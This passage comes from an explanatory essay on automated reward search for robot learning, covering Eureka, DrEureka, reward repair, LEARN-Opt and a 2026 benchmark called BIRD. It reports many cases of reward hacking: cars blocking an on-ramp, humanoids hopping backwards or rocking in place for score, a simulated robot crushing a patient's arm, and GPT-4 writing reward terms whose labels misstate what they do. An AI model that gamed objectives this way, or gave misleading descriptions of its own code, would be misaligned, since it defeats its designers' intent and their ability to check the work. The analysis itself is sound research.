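Faust and colleagues made the same decision when they selected humanoids by distance alone, leaving the search free to change the weights on effort and impact. To test whether the gains came from the reward or just from trying many settings, they gave the same number of trials to a search over the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. With the SAC algorithm, the reward search did better on all four tasks and scored 489% higher on the humanoid's travelling task. With PPO, it did better on two of the four. Changing the reward was therefore often a better use of the same computation, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the algorithm.

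*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used an even simpler *F*. It searched for reward weights for robot navigation and scored the agents on the task's true objective, such as reaching the destination. Faust and colleagues explain that a sparse objective worked there because many of the test destinations were close and easy to reach, so even weak agents sometimes succeeded and the search could distinguish between them.

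### When no written objective is fully trusted

Two other approaches don't require any written reward to be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights that the designer wrote, and let φ̃ describe the behaviour those weights produce in the designer's environment, such as how many grass squares the robot crosses. The probability that the designer's true weights are *w* is then

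$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

*P*(*w*) is the probability of the weights *w* before anyone sees the written reward. A larger β means assuming a more competent designer. *Z*(*w*) corrects for weights that would give every behaviour a high score.

In the main example, the designer writes a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The first map has no lava, so a true reward with a huge penalty for lava explains the designer's choice just as well as one with no penalty. The robot draws several possible rewards from the distribution and plans for the worst of them. If three samples value a lava square at −3, 0 and 2, the robot uses −3 and goes around the square.

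This worked reliably when the robot could tell the terrain types apart. It worked less well when a classifier that had never seen lava first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold that the designer hadn't thought of. They also model designers' errors as independent, but many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made the same mistake.

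Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect more information from people instead. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a correction *g*, a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, an agent trains on the sum of the two. A person then compares examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method adjusts *g* to fit these choices, using a standard model in which the probability of preferring example *A* to example *B* is

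$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where *r*(*A*) is the total repaired reward for *A*. Two further penalties limit the changes. One keeps *g* near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The other applies to pairs that it ranked wrongly, and favours lowering the score of the worse example over raising that of the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous to some bad behaviour.

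They tested the method on four tasks whose hand-written rewards have known faults: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the reward is the average speed of the vehicles, and automated cars learn to raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the motorway. On all four tasks, agents trained on repaired rewards did better than the reference policy, and by the end they matched or beat every comparison method, including learning a reward from people's choices alone.

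A computer made the choices in these experiments, using the true reward with some random error. A person comparing two recordings of traffic would have to notice the queue on the on-ramp. In this method, the person's judgements replace a written *F* and can miss the same things.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free choices based on how far each example falls short of the best possible actions. The result also means that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but only for a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. The repaired reward can still be faulty for other policies, and in the insulin task, training on it for much longer eventually made the patient's results worse.

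Inverse reward design can protect a robot from lava that nobody has seen, but it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. Reward repair can learn that gold is good, but it can correct a fault only after it has shown up in some agent's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer, which would combine the two approaches.

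### A test for either level

People's comparisons can also test a reward before anyone trains an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, which are complete records of behaviour, and the coefficient compares that ranking with the order of their returns:

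$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

*P* counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. *X* counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y* counts those tied only in the person's. This is the version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. A value of 1 means the rankings fully agree, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

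Their example is a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The person also ranks a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which places it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

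The junction reward from earlier also gets 0.67 on these four options, because it gives the gamble a higher expected return (−0.29) than staying put (−1). Without the gamble, its coefficient would be 1. The coefficient therefore depends on which trajectories people rank. It also counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about a 10% risk of crashing lowers it as much as one about a slightly bumpy ride.

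Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the hunger and thirst grid. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The ranking came from the grid's own measure of success, so the study tested whether agreement between *R* and *F* predicts good training, which it mostly did in that grid.

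In a second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to pairs of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

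The coefficient can also test an outer objective. In the dishwashing example, the original *F* ranked the dish-throwing policy first, while the designer would rank it last. The two rankings disagree on two of the three pairs of policies, which gives a coefficient of −0.33. With the breakage check, they agree on all three pairs and the coefficient is 1.

A low coefficient is a clearer warning about *F* than about *R*, because *R* can usefully differ from the designer's ranking of behaviour. Potential-based hints in *R* don't affect the coefficient as long as the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states, but other useful differences do, such as the penalty for fish in Sorg's reward for short-lived agents. Such differences aren't useful in *F*, because its only purpose is to rank behaviour as the designer would.

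Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training objective by replacing the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function that gradient methods can maximise. On three simulated control tasks, the resulting rewards trained agents at least as well as rewards learned with the standard method. But a designer who trains a reward on one set of rankings needs a new set to test it.

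## Rewards written as code by a language model

In most of the searches so far, either people listed the terms a reward could contain, or a neural network learned a reward that nobody could read. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model chooses the terms and writes them as a short program, so the reward can take almost any form and people can still read it. Eureka made reward search common, and many later systems build on it or use it as a baseline.

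### From simulator code to reward code

The language model, GPT-4, receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense. From these it writes 16 candidate rewards. Some contain bugs and won't run, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran. As in the earlier button-pressing example, GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions each round from the winning program and an automatic summary of its training. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, so each task had up to 400 candidates.

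In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. An early reward added *e<sup>v</sup>*, for forward speed *v*, to *e<sup>h</sup>*, for torso height *h*. During training the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both terms, on the grounds that the height term was having little effect, and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When the researchers withheld the term-by-term numbers and gave GPT-4 only the values of *F*, average performance across nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

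### The results, and what has happened since

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to passing objects between two robot hands. Its rewards matched or beat the ones written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 tasks (83%), with an average improvement of 52%.

The selection process gave Eureka an advantage over the human designers, who had written one reward per task. Eureka picked from hundreds of candidates using the same *F* that decided the final comparison. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues retrained agents five times on each final reward, which corrects for some of the luck in the search.

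The Eureka paper also reports searches that started from the human-written rewards. Eureka improved every reward tested, including some that were poor. The paper suggests that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. If so, that supports the defenders' claim that people are better at stating outcomes than at scoring individual steps.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. NVIDIA has retired the simulator, and much smaller language models can do what GPT-4 did. Cardenoso and Caarls (*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, 2025) reran Eureka with the small model GPT-4.1-nano on five tasks in the newer simulator. The best rewards from their own system, LEARN-Opt, beat Eureka's on three tasks and came close on the other two. URDP, the similar method mentioned earlier, produced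 fewer than half as many rewards that gave high scores for failure.

Cardenoso and Caarls also found that, over ten searches per task, the average reward from either system was worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. With a stronger model the average might be better, but Ma and colleagues' main results are for the best of five searches, so they don't show how well a single search does.

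### One-line objectives

Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own success measures as *F* instead of writing new ones. Nearly all of these measures fit on one line.

| Task | What the robot should do | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained since the previous step |
| Kettle | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |
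| PushBlock | Push two blocks to separate goals | 1 if both are within 0.1 of their goals, 0.5 if only the left one is |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door, according to its description, though its name suggests opening one | 1 if the door-handle distance is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |

A reader can find a flaw in each of these in a minute or two. The humanoid's *F* omits posture, balance and strain on the joints. The kettle's *F* doesn't involve water. Starting from the human reward, one round of Eureka raised success on the kettle task from 11% to 91%, but a robot could count as successful by holding the spout beside the bucket without pouring any water. In PushBlock, moving only the left block earns half marks, while moving only the right block earns none.

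The door objective may be a misprint. A second task, DoorOpenInward, is also described as closing an open door, but its *F* requires a distance *above* 0.5. No door position can pass both tests, even though the two tasks are described as having the same goal. Ma and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy.

An *F* like this is short and easy to check, as the defenders say. But nobody had corrected these faults by the time they appeared in Ma and colleagues' appendix, and GPT-4 made up to 400 attempts per task to raise the scores. This is partly excusable because the benchmarks are meant for comparing learning algorithms, which doesn't require the kettle to pour. Someone who wanted a robot to make tea would have more reason to check for such faults.

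### Rewards that differ from the human ones

To find out whether GPT-4 was reproducing familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues computed Eureka's reward and the human reward for each step of Eureka's training runs on nine tasks, then correlated the two. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but trained better agents, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative. One reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward, yet it improved on training directly on *F* by about 12 times as much as the human reward did.

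It would be easy to read too much into this. The correlation compares rewards one step at a time, and two rewards can disagree at most steps while favouring the same behaviour in the end. Potential-based hints, for instance, change the reward for individual steps without changing the best policy. The cabinet reward, which Ma and colleagues print, has an unsurprising goal:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 20d} + e^{-20(l + r)} + e^{20x}$$

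Here *d* is the gripper's distance from the handle, *l* and *r* are the distances of its two fingers, and *x* is how far the drawer is open. Under *F*, the drawer counts as open once *x* passes 0.39. At that point the last term is about 2,440, while neither of the other two can exceed 1. The reward is therefore almost entirely for opening the drawer, which *F* also measures, but it rises unusually steeply as the drawer opens.

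### What people's comments added to *F*

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Eureka needs an *F* that people can define easily, and that "running in a stable gait" is hard to put into a formula. So they tried training the humanoid without *F*. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, a person watched the trained robot, and that person's comment replaced the automatic summary.

The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized energy use, joint strain and falling. The robot moved forward in squat jumps. After a person asked for running, it walked like a duck, with alternating legs but a very low torso. After the person commented on the torso, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next reward function dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person noticed and asked for it back.

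Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of the resulting robot and of the one that Eureka had trained with *F*. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. That robot would have scored lower on *F*, because *F* measures only forward progress.

This is good evidence that *F* left out something people cared about. It is weaker evidence that reward search fixes such omissions, because each round produced only one candidate and so there was nothing to select from. The procedure was closer to ordinary trial and error, with a person judging the behaviour by eye and GPT-4 writing the code. The person also needed to see three rounds of bad gaits to find out what to ask for, much as the owner of the dishwashing robot learned about breakages by finding broken dishes on the floor.

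### Safety instructions and a real robot

Straining a simulated robot's motors does not damage them, so a search that scores agents in simulation does not favour rewards that protect the motors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to real robots in *DrEureka* and tested how much this matters. They point out that agents can often raise their simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, which pushes the search towards rewards without safety terms.

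Their main task was to make a small four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. *F* added up

$$e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$$

over all steps, where *v* is the forward speed. In one version, the prompt asked only for that speed. In the other, it also asked for a steady torso at a given height, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits, and told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot.

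| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Speed and safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |

Without the instructions, the policy ran fast in simulation but could not walk at all on the real robot. Putting the average speeds into the formula gives rough values of *F* for the two policies. In simulation, the policy that failed on the real robot scores about 0.89 per step and the one that worked scores about 0.70, so a search would keep the wrong one. On the real robot, the policy that worked scores about 0.08 and the other scores almost zero. The formula ranks the policies correctly there, so the problem came from measuring *F* in a simulator where behavior that fails on the real robot can succeed.

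Even when the prompt asked only for speed, GPT-4 included some safety terms in the reward, penalising jerky actions and body rotation. But it added the terms together, so enough speed could make up for rough movement. When the prompt included safety instructions, GPT-4 multiplied five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A step on which any joint passes its limit then earns nothing, however fast the robot is going.

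The instructions changed which rewards GPT-4 proposed, but *F* still determined which one won. *F* had no term for safety, so the proposal that restrained the robot least could still win. That didn't ruin the result here, but a longer search would have more chances to find a reward whose safety terms have no real effect. An important requirement is safer in *F*, or in a test that every winner has to pass.

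In the last stage of their method, Ma and colleagues used the winning reward to train 16 policies, each under a different set of random variations in friction, motor strength and other physical properties. Scores from different simulated conditions weren't comparable, so they tested all 16 policies on the real robot. The policies averaged 1.66 metres per second and the best reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for a setup designed by people.

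When GPT-4 chose the random variation without guidance about sensible ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously in hardware tests, and many triggered the motors' emergency cut-off.

### Does reading the code predict the behaviour?

The jerky policies and the good ones had trained on the same reward program. Someone who read its terms for smoothness and a steady torso would have expected both to move carefully. Reading a reward function can show which behavior it rewards, but whether an agent learns that behavior also depends on the training conditions.

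It can be hard to see even what the program rewards. Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's rewards as clean and interpretable, and contrast one for PushBlock with the human version, which is cluttered with disabled lines from earlier attempts. Eureka's version is tidier, but the task has two blocks, and the code includes the position of only one object and rewards bringing that object close to both goals.

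In another of their examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4 added what it called a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Above a speed of 5, the penalty is

$$e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$$

where ω is the speed of rotation. Just above the threshold this is close to 1. At a speed of 5.1 it has dropped to 0.37, and at 6 it is 0.00005, so the penalty *disappears* as the object spins faster. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added it, though with one training run per reward that may have been luck. *F* counted only the orientations reached, so the search had no way to tell that the penalty did the opposite of what its name promised.

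The humanoid rewards contain a similar mistake. GPT-4 labelled one term as a penalty for having both feet off the ground, but the term checks whether entries 54 and 55 in the robot's list of observations are zero. In the simulator code GPT-4 worked from, those entries are forces at two joints, and the force sensors' readings start at entry 75. Another term, for "alternating leg movements", measures the gap between two joint positions at a single moment, so a robot could earn this reward by holding one pose. Both terms remained in the last version. The person giving comments caught the missing torso penalty but didn't mention these two terms.

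Reward code is legible in a limited but useful sense. GPT-4 writes the names and comments to describe what the formulas do, and these descriptions can be wrong. A patient reader can check the formulas by putting in a few numbers or looking up what a variable refers to, and can check far less in the network that Zheng and colleagues trained. But when a search produces hundreds of programs, people are unlikely to read any except the winner this closely.

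### Selecting rewards without a written *F*

If a written *F* leaves things out, people can instead choose between candidates directly. *REvolve* (2024) does this with an evolutionary search in which GPT-4 mutates and combines reward programs. People's preferences become the fitness scores, and their written comments guide GPT-4's next changes. The reward remains code because people's choices decide which programs survive, whereas in the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues they train a neural network that corrects the reward.

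This kind of selection can reject a duck walk without anyone defining one, but it misses problems people don't see, such as an overheating motor or a crash that happens once in 1,000 trips. It also takes a lot of people's time, since a search as large as Eureka's would produce up to 400 trained agents per task. Ma and colleagues suggested that models that can watch video could write the comments instead.

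Demonstrations are another substitute. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) searched for a reward that teaches an agent to copy an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. For each action in each situation, it estimates a number *x*, which is positive if the expert takes that action more often than the agent does and negative if less often. A formula then turns *x* into a reward.

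Researchers had derived several such formulas by hand. Chirra and colleagues had a language model recombine them, trained agents on 200 new candidates, and scored each by how far the agent's behaviour ended up from the expert's. Their *F* was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of data points into the other. The winner was

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(x)\,[\tanh(x) + 1] = \sigma(x)\,\sigma(2x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

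In the game used for the search, this formula brought agents 20% closer to the expert than the best hand-derived formula did and raised their normalised game scores by 12.5%. It also did well in other games, on simulated robots and with a second learning algorithm.

This *F* replaces a written description of good play with demonstrations, which someone has to supply. The ten demonstrations for each task came from another trained agent, so a written reward probably still defined good play indirectly, through that agent's training. The demonstrations also don't cover situations that the expert never met. Chirra and colleagues note that an agent that copies an expert can also copy the expert's biases and harmful habits. An *F* that measures distance from demonstrations would count those as successes.

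The formula is short but hard to understand. When *x* is −2, the reward is less than 1% of its value when *x* is 0, while a widely used older formula, ln(1 + *e<sup>x</sup>*), still gives 18%. To see why this steeper drop might help, Chirra and colleagues had to plot the values of *x* from training. Most lay between −1 and 0, and values near −2 came from almost random behaviour, which the new formula barely rewards. They warn that automated discovery obscures an algorithm's properties and makes this kind of analysis essential. The full reward is much harder to read than the formula, because *x* comes from a network that keeps changing during training.

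### Letting the language model write *F* too

Cardenoso and Caarls object that Eureka can refine a reward but needs a person to supply *F*, the measure of good performance. In LEARN-Opt, a language model also defines that measure. It reads a description of the robot and the task, proposes a way to measure success, and writes code that computes the measure and ranks the candidates. It does this three times, and the three resulting programs vote on the winner.

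LEARN-Opt is a clear case of the risk moving up a level. The model can make the same mistake about the task in both *R* and *F*, and the search will then reward that mistake. Voting helps when one judge chooses a bad measure, but much less when all three share a mistake, which is fairly likely when the same model wrote them all. A person could still read the three measures before the search continues, but LEARN-Opt is designed to remove that work.

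The experiments still relied partly on measures written by people. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote one for each task, such as average forward speed for the humanoid. LEARN-Opt had no access to these measures during its search, but the researchers used them afterwards to find the best of its ten searches. This selection matters a great deal when the average search produces a reward worse than the default. A user without a measure would not know which of the ten results to keep.

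Some work from 2026 tests success separately from the reward that agents train on. Metoyer's search, *Causal Reward World Models* and *A Bird's-Eye View* all do this. *A Bird's-Eye View* compares several of these methods under equal conditions and scores agents by whether they complete the task. A separate test can reveal that a penalty rewards fast spinning if the spinning makes the robot fail, but a test that checks only the position of a kettle's spout will miss that the kettle never pours.

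## A 2026 benchmark in which high scores hid bad behaviour

Showing people the trained robots and comparing their ratings with the scores can reveal policies that score well but behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, made this comparison for policies from several search methods. It is probably the most direct test so far of whether such searches produce the behaviour people want.

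The researchers built a shared framework called BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), which describes each of 14 published methods as a list of settings for the stages of a reward search. They compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks from four suites. A search ran for five rounds of eight candidate rewards, so it trained 40 policies. Within a suite, every method used the same learning algorithm and number of steps per policy. The exception was CARD, which writes one reward per round and so used only about a tenth as much training. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

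Under these conditions, no method consistently beat the others by a clear margin, although REvolve did best on three of the suites, with an automatic score standing in for people's preferences. The researchers also tested 30 individual features of the methods by switching each one on. Only four clearly helped, including ranking candidates by plain task success. This slightly supports the checkability reply, but the test is partly circular because task success was also the final score on most of the tasks used.

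The winning rewards were fairly ordinary. On Meta-World, a suite of table-top tasks for a robot arm, their EPIC distance from the reward supplied with each task was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Later rounds didn't reduce this distance, and smaller distances weren't associated with better scores.

### What the searches were maximising

People wrote two measures for each task in BIRD. The *reference reward* is the environment's own dense reward, which the researchers hid from the model writing the candidates. The *benchmark score* is a simpler measure of how well a finished policy does the task. Either could serve as *F*.

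According to the paper's general description, most methods ranked candidates by the benchmark score, but its detailed settings show that this was true only on Meta-World. On the other three suites, the methods that used a written objective ranked candidates by their total reference reward. In those suites, *F* was a dense hand-written reward, which is what defenders of reward search hope to replace with a simple *F*.

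| Suite | *F* during the search | Score compared with people's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Share of episodes with success on at least one step | The same success measure | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | Dense reward, mostly speed or closeness to a target minus a cost for effort | A physical quantity, such as distance travelled | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm helping a patient) | Dense reward with terms for distance, speed and force | Share of steps with the tool on target and a force condition met | 0.36 |
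| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walking or crawling) | Dense reward with terms for posture, speed and effort | The same dense reward, as a share of the total that counts as success | 0.26 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between scores and the human study's completion ratings. In that study, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated completion (did the robot do the task?) and, for most clips, naturalness (did it do the task the way they expected?) on five-point scales.

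These results give the checkability reply weak support. People agreed most with the score in Meta-World, where *F* was a simple success rate, and least where a dense reward served as both *F* and the score. But Meta-World's tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, are also the easiest to judge by eye, which may explain the agreement. The correlations are also uncertain, especially for Assistax, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.76.

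The two lowest correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the average score was 0.33 and the average human rating 0.10, because the reward gave credit for movement that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling. On Assistax, the average score was 0.24 and the average human rating 0.45. The robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot, so the simple score was probably more accurate than their ratings.

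Even Meta-World's success rate has a loophole. An episode counts as a success if the goal condition holds on any single step, so a robot can succeed by pushing an object across its target and off the other side. *Chunking the Critic* (2025), a study of a learning algorithm, uses the same tasks but counts only episodes that end with the condition met. A reader can find this loophole by reading the rule and close it by changing a few words.

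Meta-World's dense rewards are harder to keep track of. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports that a second set of rewards overwrote the original at some point. On the pick-and-place task, the highest reward per step is about 1,200 in the first set and 10 in the second.

### Hopping backwards and rocking in place

The clearest gaming was on HumanoidBench. Of the 67 trained policies that the raters saw, 9 earned more than 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some of the robots flailed their limbs. To check whether this was just a quirk of reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the loopholes were in the reward.

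Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, published the formulas, which show how this is possible. The reward for each step of the crawling task is

$$R = \text{tunnel} \times (0.1\,e + 0.25\,h + 0.25\,o + 0.4\,v)$$

The first factor is 1 inside the tunnel. The other terms, which are at most 1, score low effort (*e*), body height (*h*), body orientation (*o*) and forward speed (*v*). A robot that holds a crawling pose in the tunnel without moving can therefore earn up to 0.6 per step, or 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A total of 700 counts as success, so this robot can reach 86% of the threshold. Rocking back and forth can earn more than staying still, because the speed term rewards each forward movement and doesn't penalize the movement back.

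The effort term explains why flailing costs so little. It is

$$e = 0.2 \times (4 + \text{average score for low effort})$$

and the average score lies between 0 and 1, so *e* never falls below 0.8. In the crawling reward, the wildest flailing loses at most 0.02 per step. In the walking reward, *e* multiplies everything else, so flailing can cost up to a fifth of the total. The walking reward's other factors are head height, an upright torso and forward speed. None of them concerns how the legs move or which way the robot faces.

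Sferrazza and colleagues define forward speed along a fixed direction in the world when they describe the walking task, but relative to the robot's own front in their appendix. Under the appendix's definition, hopping backwards should earn very little reward, so a careful reader would have concluded that this loophole didn't exist. Since the hopping policy scored well, the code presumably uses the fixed direction.

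A simpler *F* would have closed one loophole, left another open and added a third, though all three are easy to spot in an objective that fits in one sentence. BIRD's simple objective for these two tasks is the robot's average forward speed as a share of the 1 metre per second target, multiplied for crawling by the share of time spent in the tunnel. Rocking in place would score close to zero. Hopping backwards would still score well if "forward" again means a fixed direction. A robot that slid through the tunnel on its back would also get full marks, whereas the dense reward would penalise its posture.

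The crawling reward wasn't hard to check either. Its formula had been public since 2024, and adding three of the weights shows that a motionless robot can earn most of the score needed for success. The flaw is easy to miss because nobody has a reason to add those weights until they suspect that a robot is standing still.

### The scratching robot

In one Assistax task, a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy from one of the searches scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues pressed a probe against 40 volunteers until each could bear no more, using a force sensor rated for only 500 newtons. The simulated figure may be too high, because the simulator treats the arm as a rigid object,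 and flesh would give way.

The target force is 3 newtons. In the reward from Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, the bonus for scratching contains the factor

$$\frac{f}{3}\,e^{-f/3}$$

where *f* is the force in newtons. It peaks at 0.37 when the force is exactly right. At 30 newtons it has already fallen to 0.0005, and at 3,000 it is zero for all practical purposes. It is also zero when the robot isn't touching the arm at all. As far as this bonus is concerned, crushing the patient's arm for a moment is no worse than lifting the tool off it for a moment. An episode has 1,000 steps, so one such step costs at most a thousandth of the bonus available.

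A simpler score wouldn't have caught this. BIRD's own measure for Assistax is the share of steps on which the tool is on target and the force condition holds, and one terrible step in 1,000 barely changes that share. Both measures add up or average over time, so they can hide an injury that takes only a moment. Requiring any winning policy to stay within a limit on the highest force in an episode would address this directly. The limit could come from the pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066, a safety specification for robots that work near people.

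Assistax also has an optional preference reward, which by default favours forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons, moderate speeds and few separate touches. The scratching policy scored poorly on it. That score also adds up over the episode, so one spike can't explain the result. For much of the time, the robot must have been too rough, moved too fast or too slowly, or made too many separate touches. Hinckeldey and colleagues had already written a measure that revealed the problem, but it was not part of the *F* that the searches used.

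### Letting a model judge the video

If written objectives leave out how a task should be done, the search could use a judge that watches the robot. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method of this kind called RDA, one of the six in the comparison. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards. After training, it examines recordings of each policy and scores every subtask from 0 to 1, with a written explanation. The search keeps the reward with the highest average,

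$$\bar s = \frac{1}{KJ} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{k,j}$$

where *s<sub>k,j</sub>* is the score for subtask *j* in recording *k*. This average is *F*, so nobody has to write a formula for success.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the humanoid leaned on the package with its chest. The judge gave this policy 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the package. The model then changed the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package. Eureka, which received only numbers, produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target.

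Over the rounds of this search, the success rate reached 100% early and stayed there, while a separate measure of how well the behaviour followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on that measure and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka had a slightly higher success rate.

Another model rated instruction-following, though. GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 graded the final videos, so anything that neither model can see in a video would have gone undetected. The judge's standard also changes during the search because the model rewrites the subtasks after each round, so a score of 0.8 in the fourth round may not mean the same as 0.8 in the first.

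The BIRD researchers tried 24 variants of RDA on four Meta-World tasks and ended with a method called ERA-U, whose success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's. In ERA-U, among other changes, the judge scores each policy twice and receives numbers from the simulator along with the images, and the search keeps the previous winner unless a new reward beats it. A second method, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the written objective instead of the judge's score. In a ranking pooled over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and the order held when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

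No search run by ERA-U had access to the benchmark score, but the researchers used that score to decide which variant to keep, so a written objective still shaped the method through their choice. The ranking also favours ERA-S as a comparison between two kinds of *F*, because the final scores were closely related to what ERA-S maximised, and on Meta-World they were identical to it. People's ratings of the two methods' robots would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't break its ratings down by method. It does report that no method, including these two, was consistently both successful and natural on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

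### What the judge cannot see

BIRD's judge received 20 still frames from each recording. Sferrazza and colleagues' humanoid receives control signals 50 times a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds and the judge gets about one frame per second. One frame per second is enough to show that a robot is lying on the floor, but not whether its legs alternate or its arms are thrashing. A burst of force lasting one step would almost certainly fall between frames, and force is hard to see in an image.

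Models also misread things that are plainly visible. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data and designed to estimate progress on tasks. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above.

In BIRD, people's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, for both low-scoring and high-scoring policies. The judge's ratings differed by about as much on low-scoring policies, but by about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. If that larger difference reflects real errors, the judge is worst at telling a good policy from a very good one, which it must do in the later rounds of a search. But the judge may be right in some of these cases. For example, it would be right to give a low rating to a robot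 hopping backwards, even if HumanoidBench gave that robot a high score.

The researchers recommend giving such judges the measurements they need, such as speed when the task is about speed. That should help, but someone still has to know which measurements matter. A designer who thinks to show the judge the contact force could also add a limit on that force to *F*.

The researchers caught some of these problems during the study. The judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result of the task, and they noticed only when they looked at the clips themselves. They then rendered the clips again from a better angle. They also found incorrect task descriptions. A fully automatic search would have continued with both errors uncorrected.

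### Will better searches make the gap wider?

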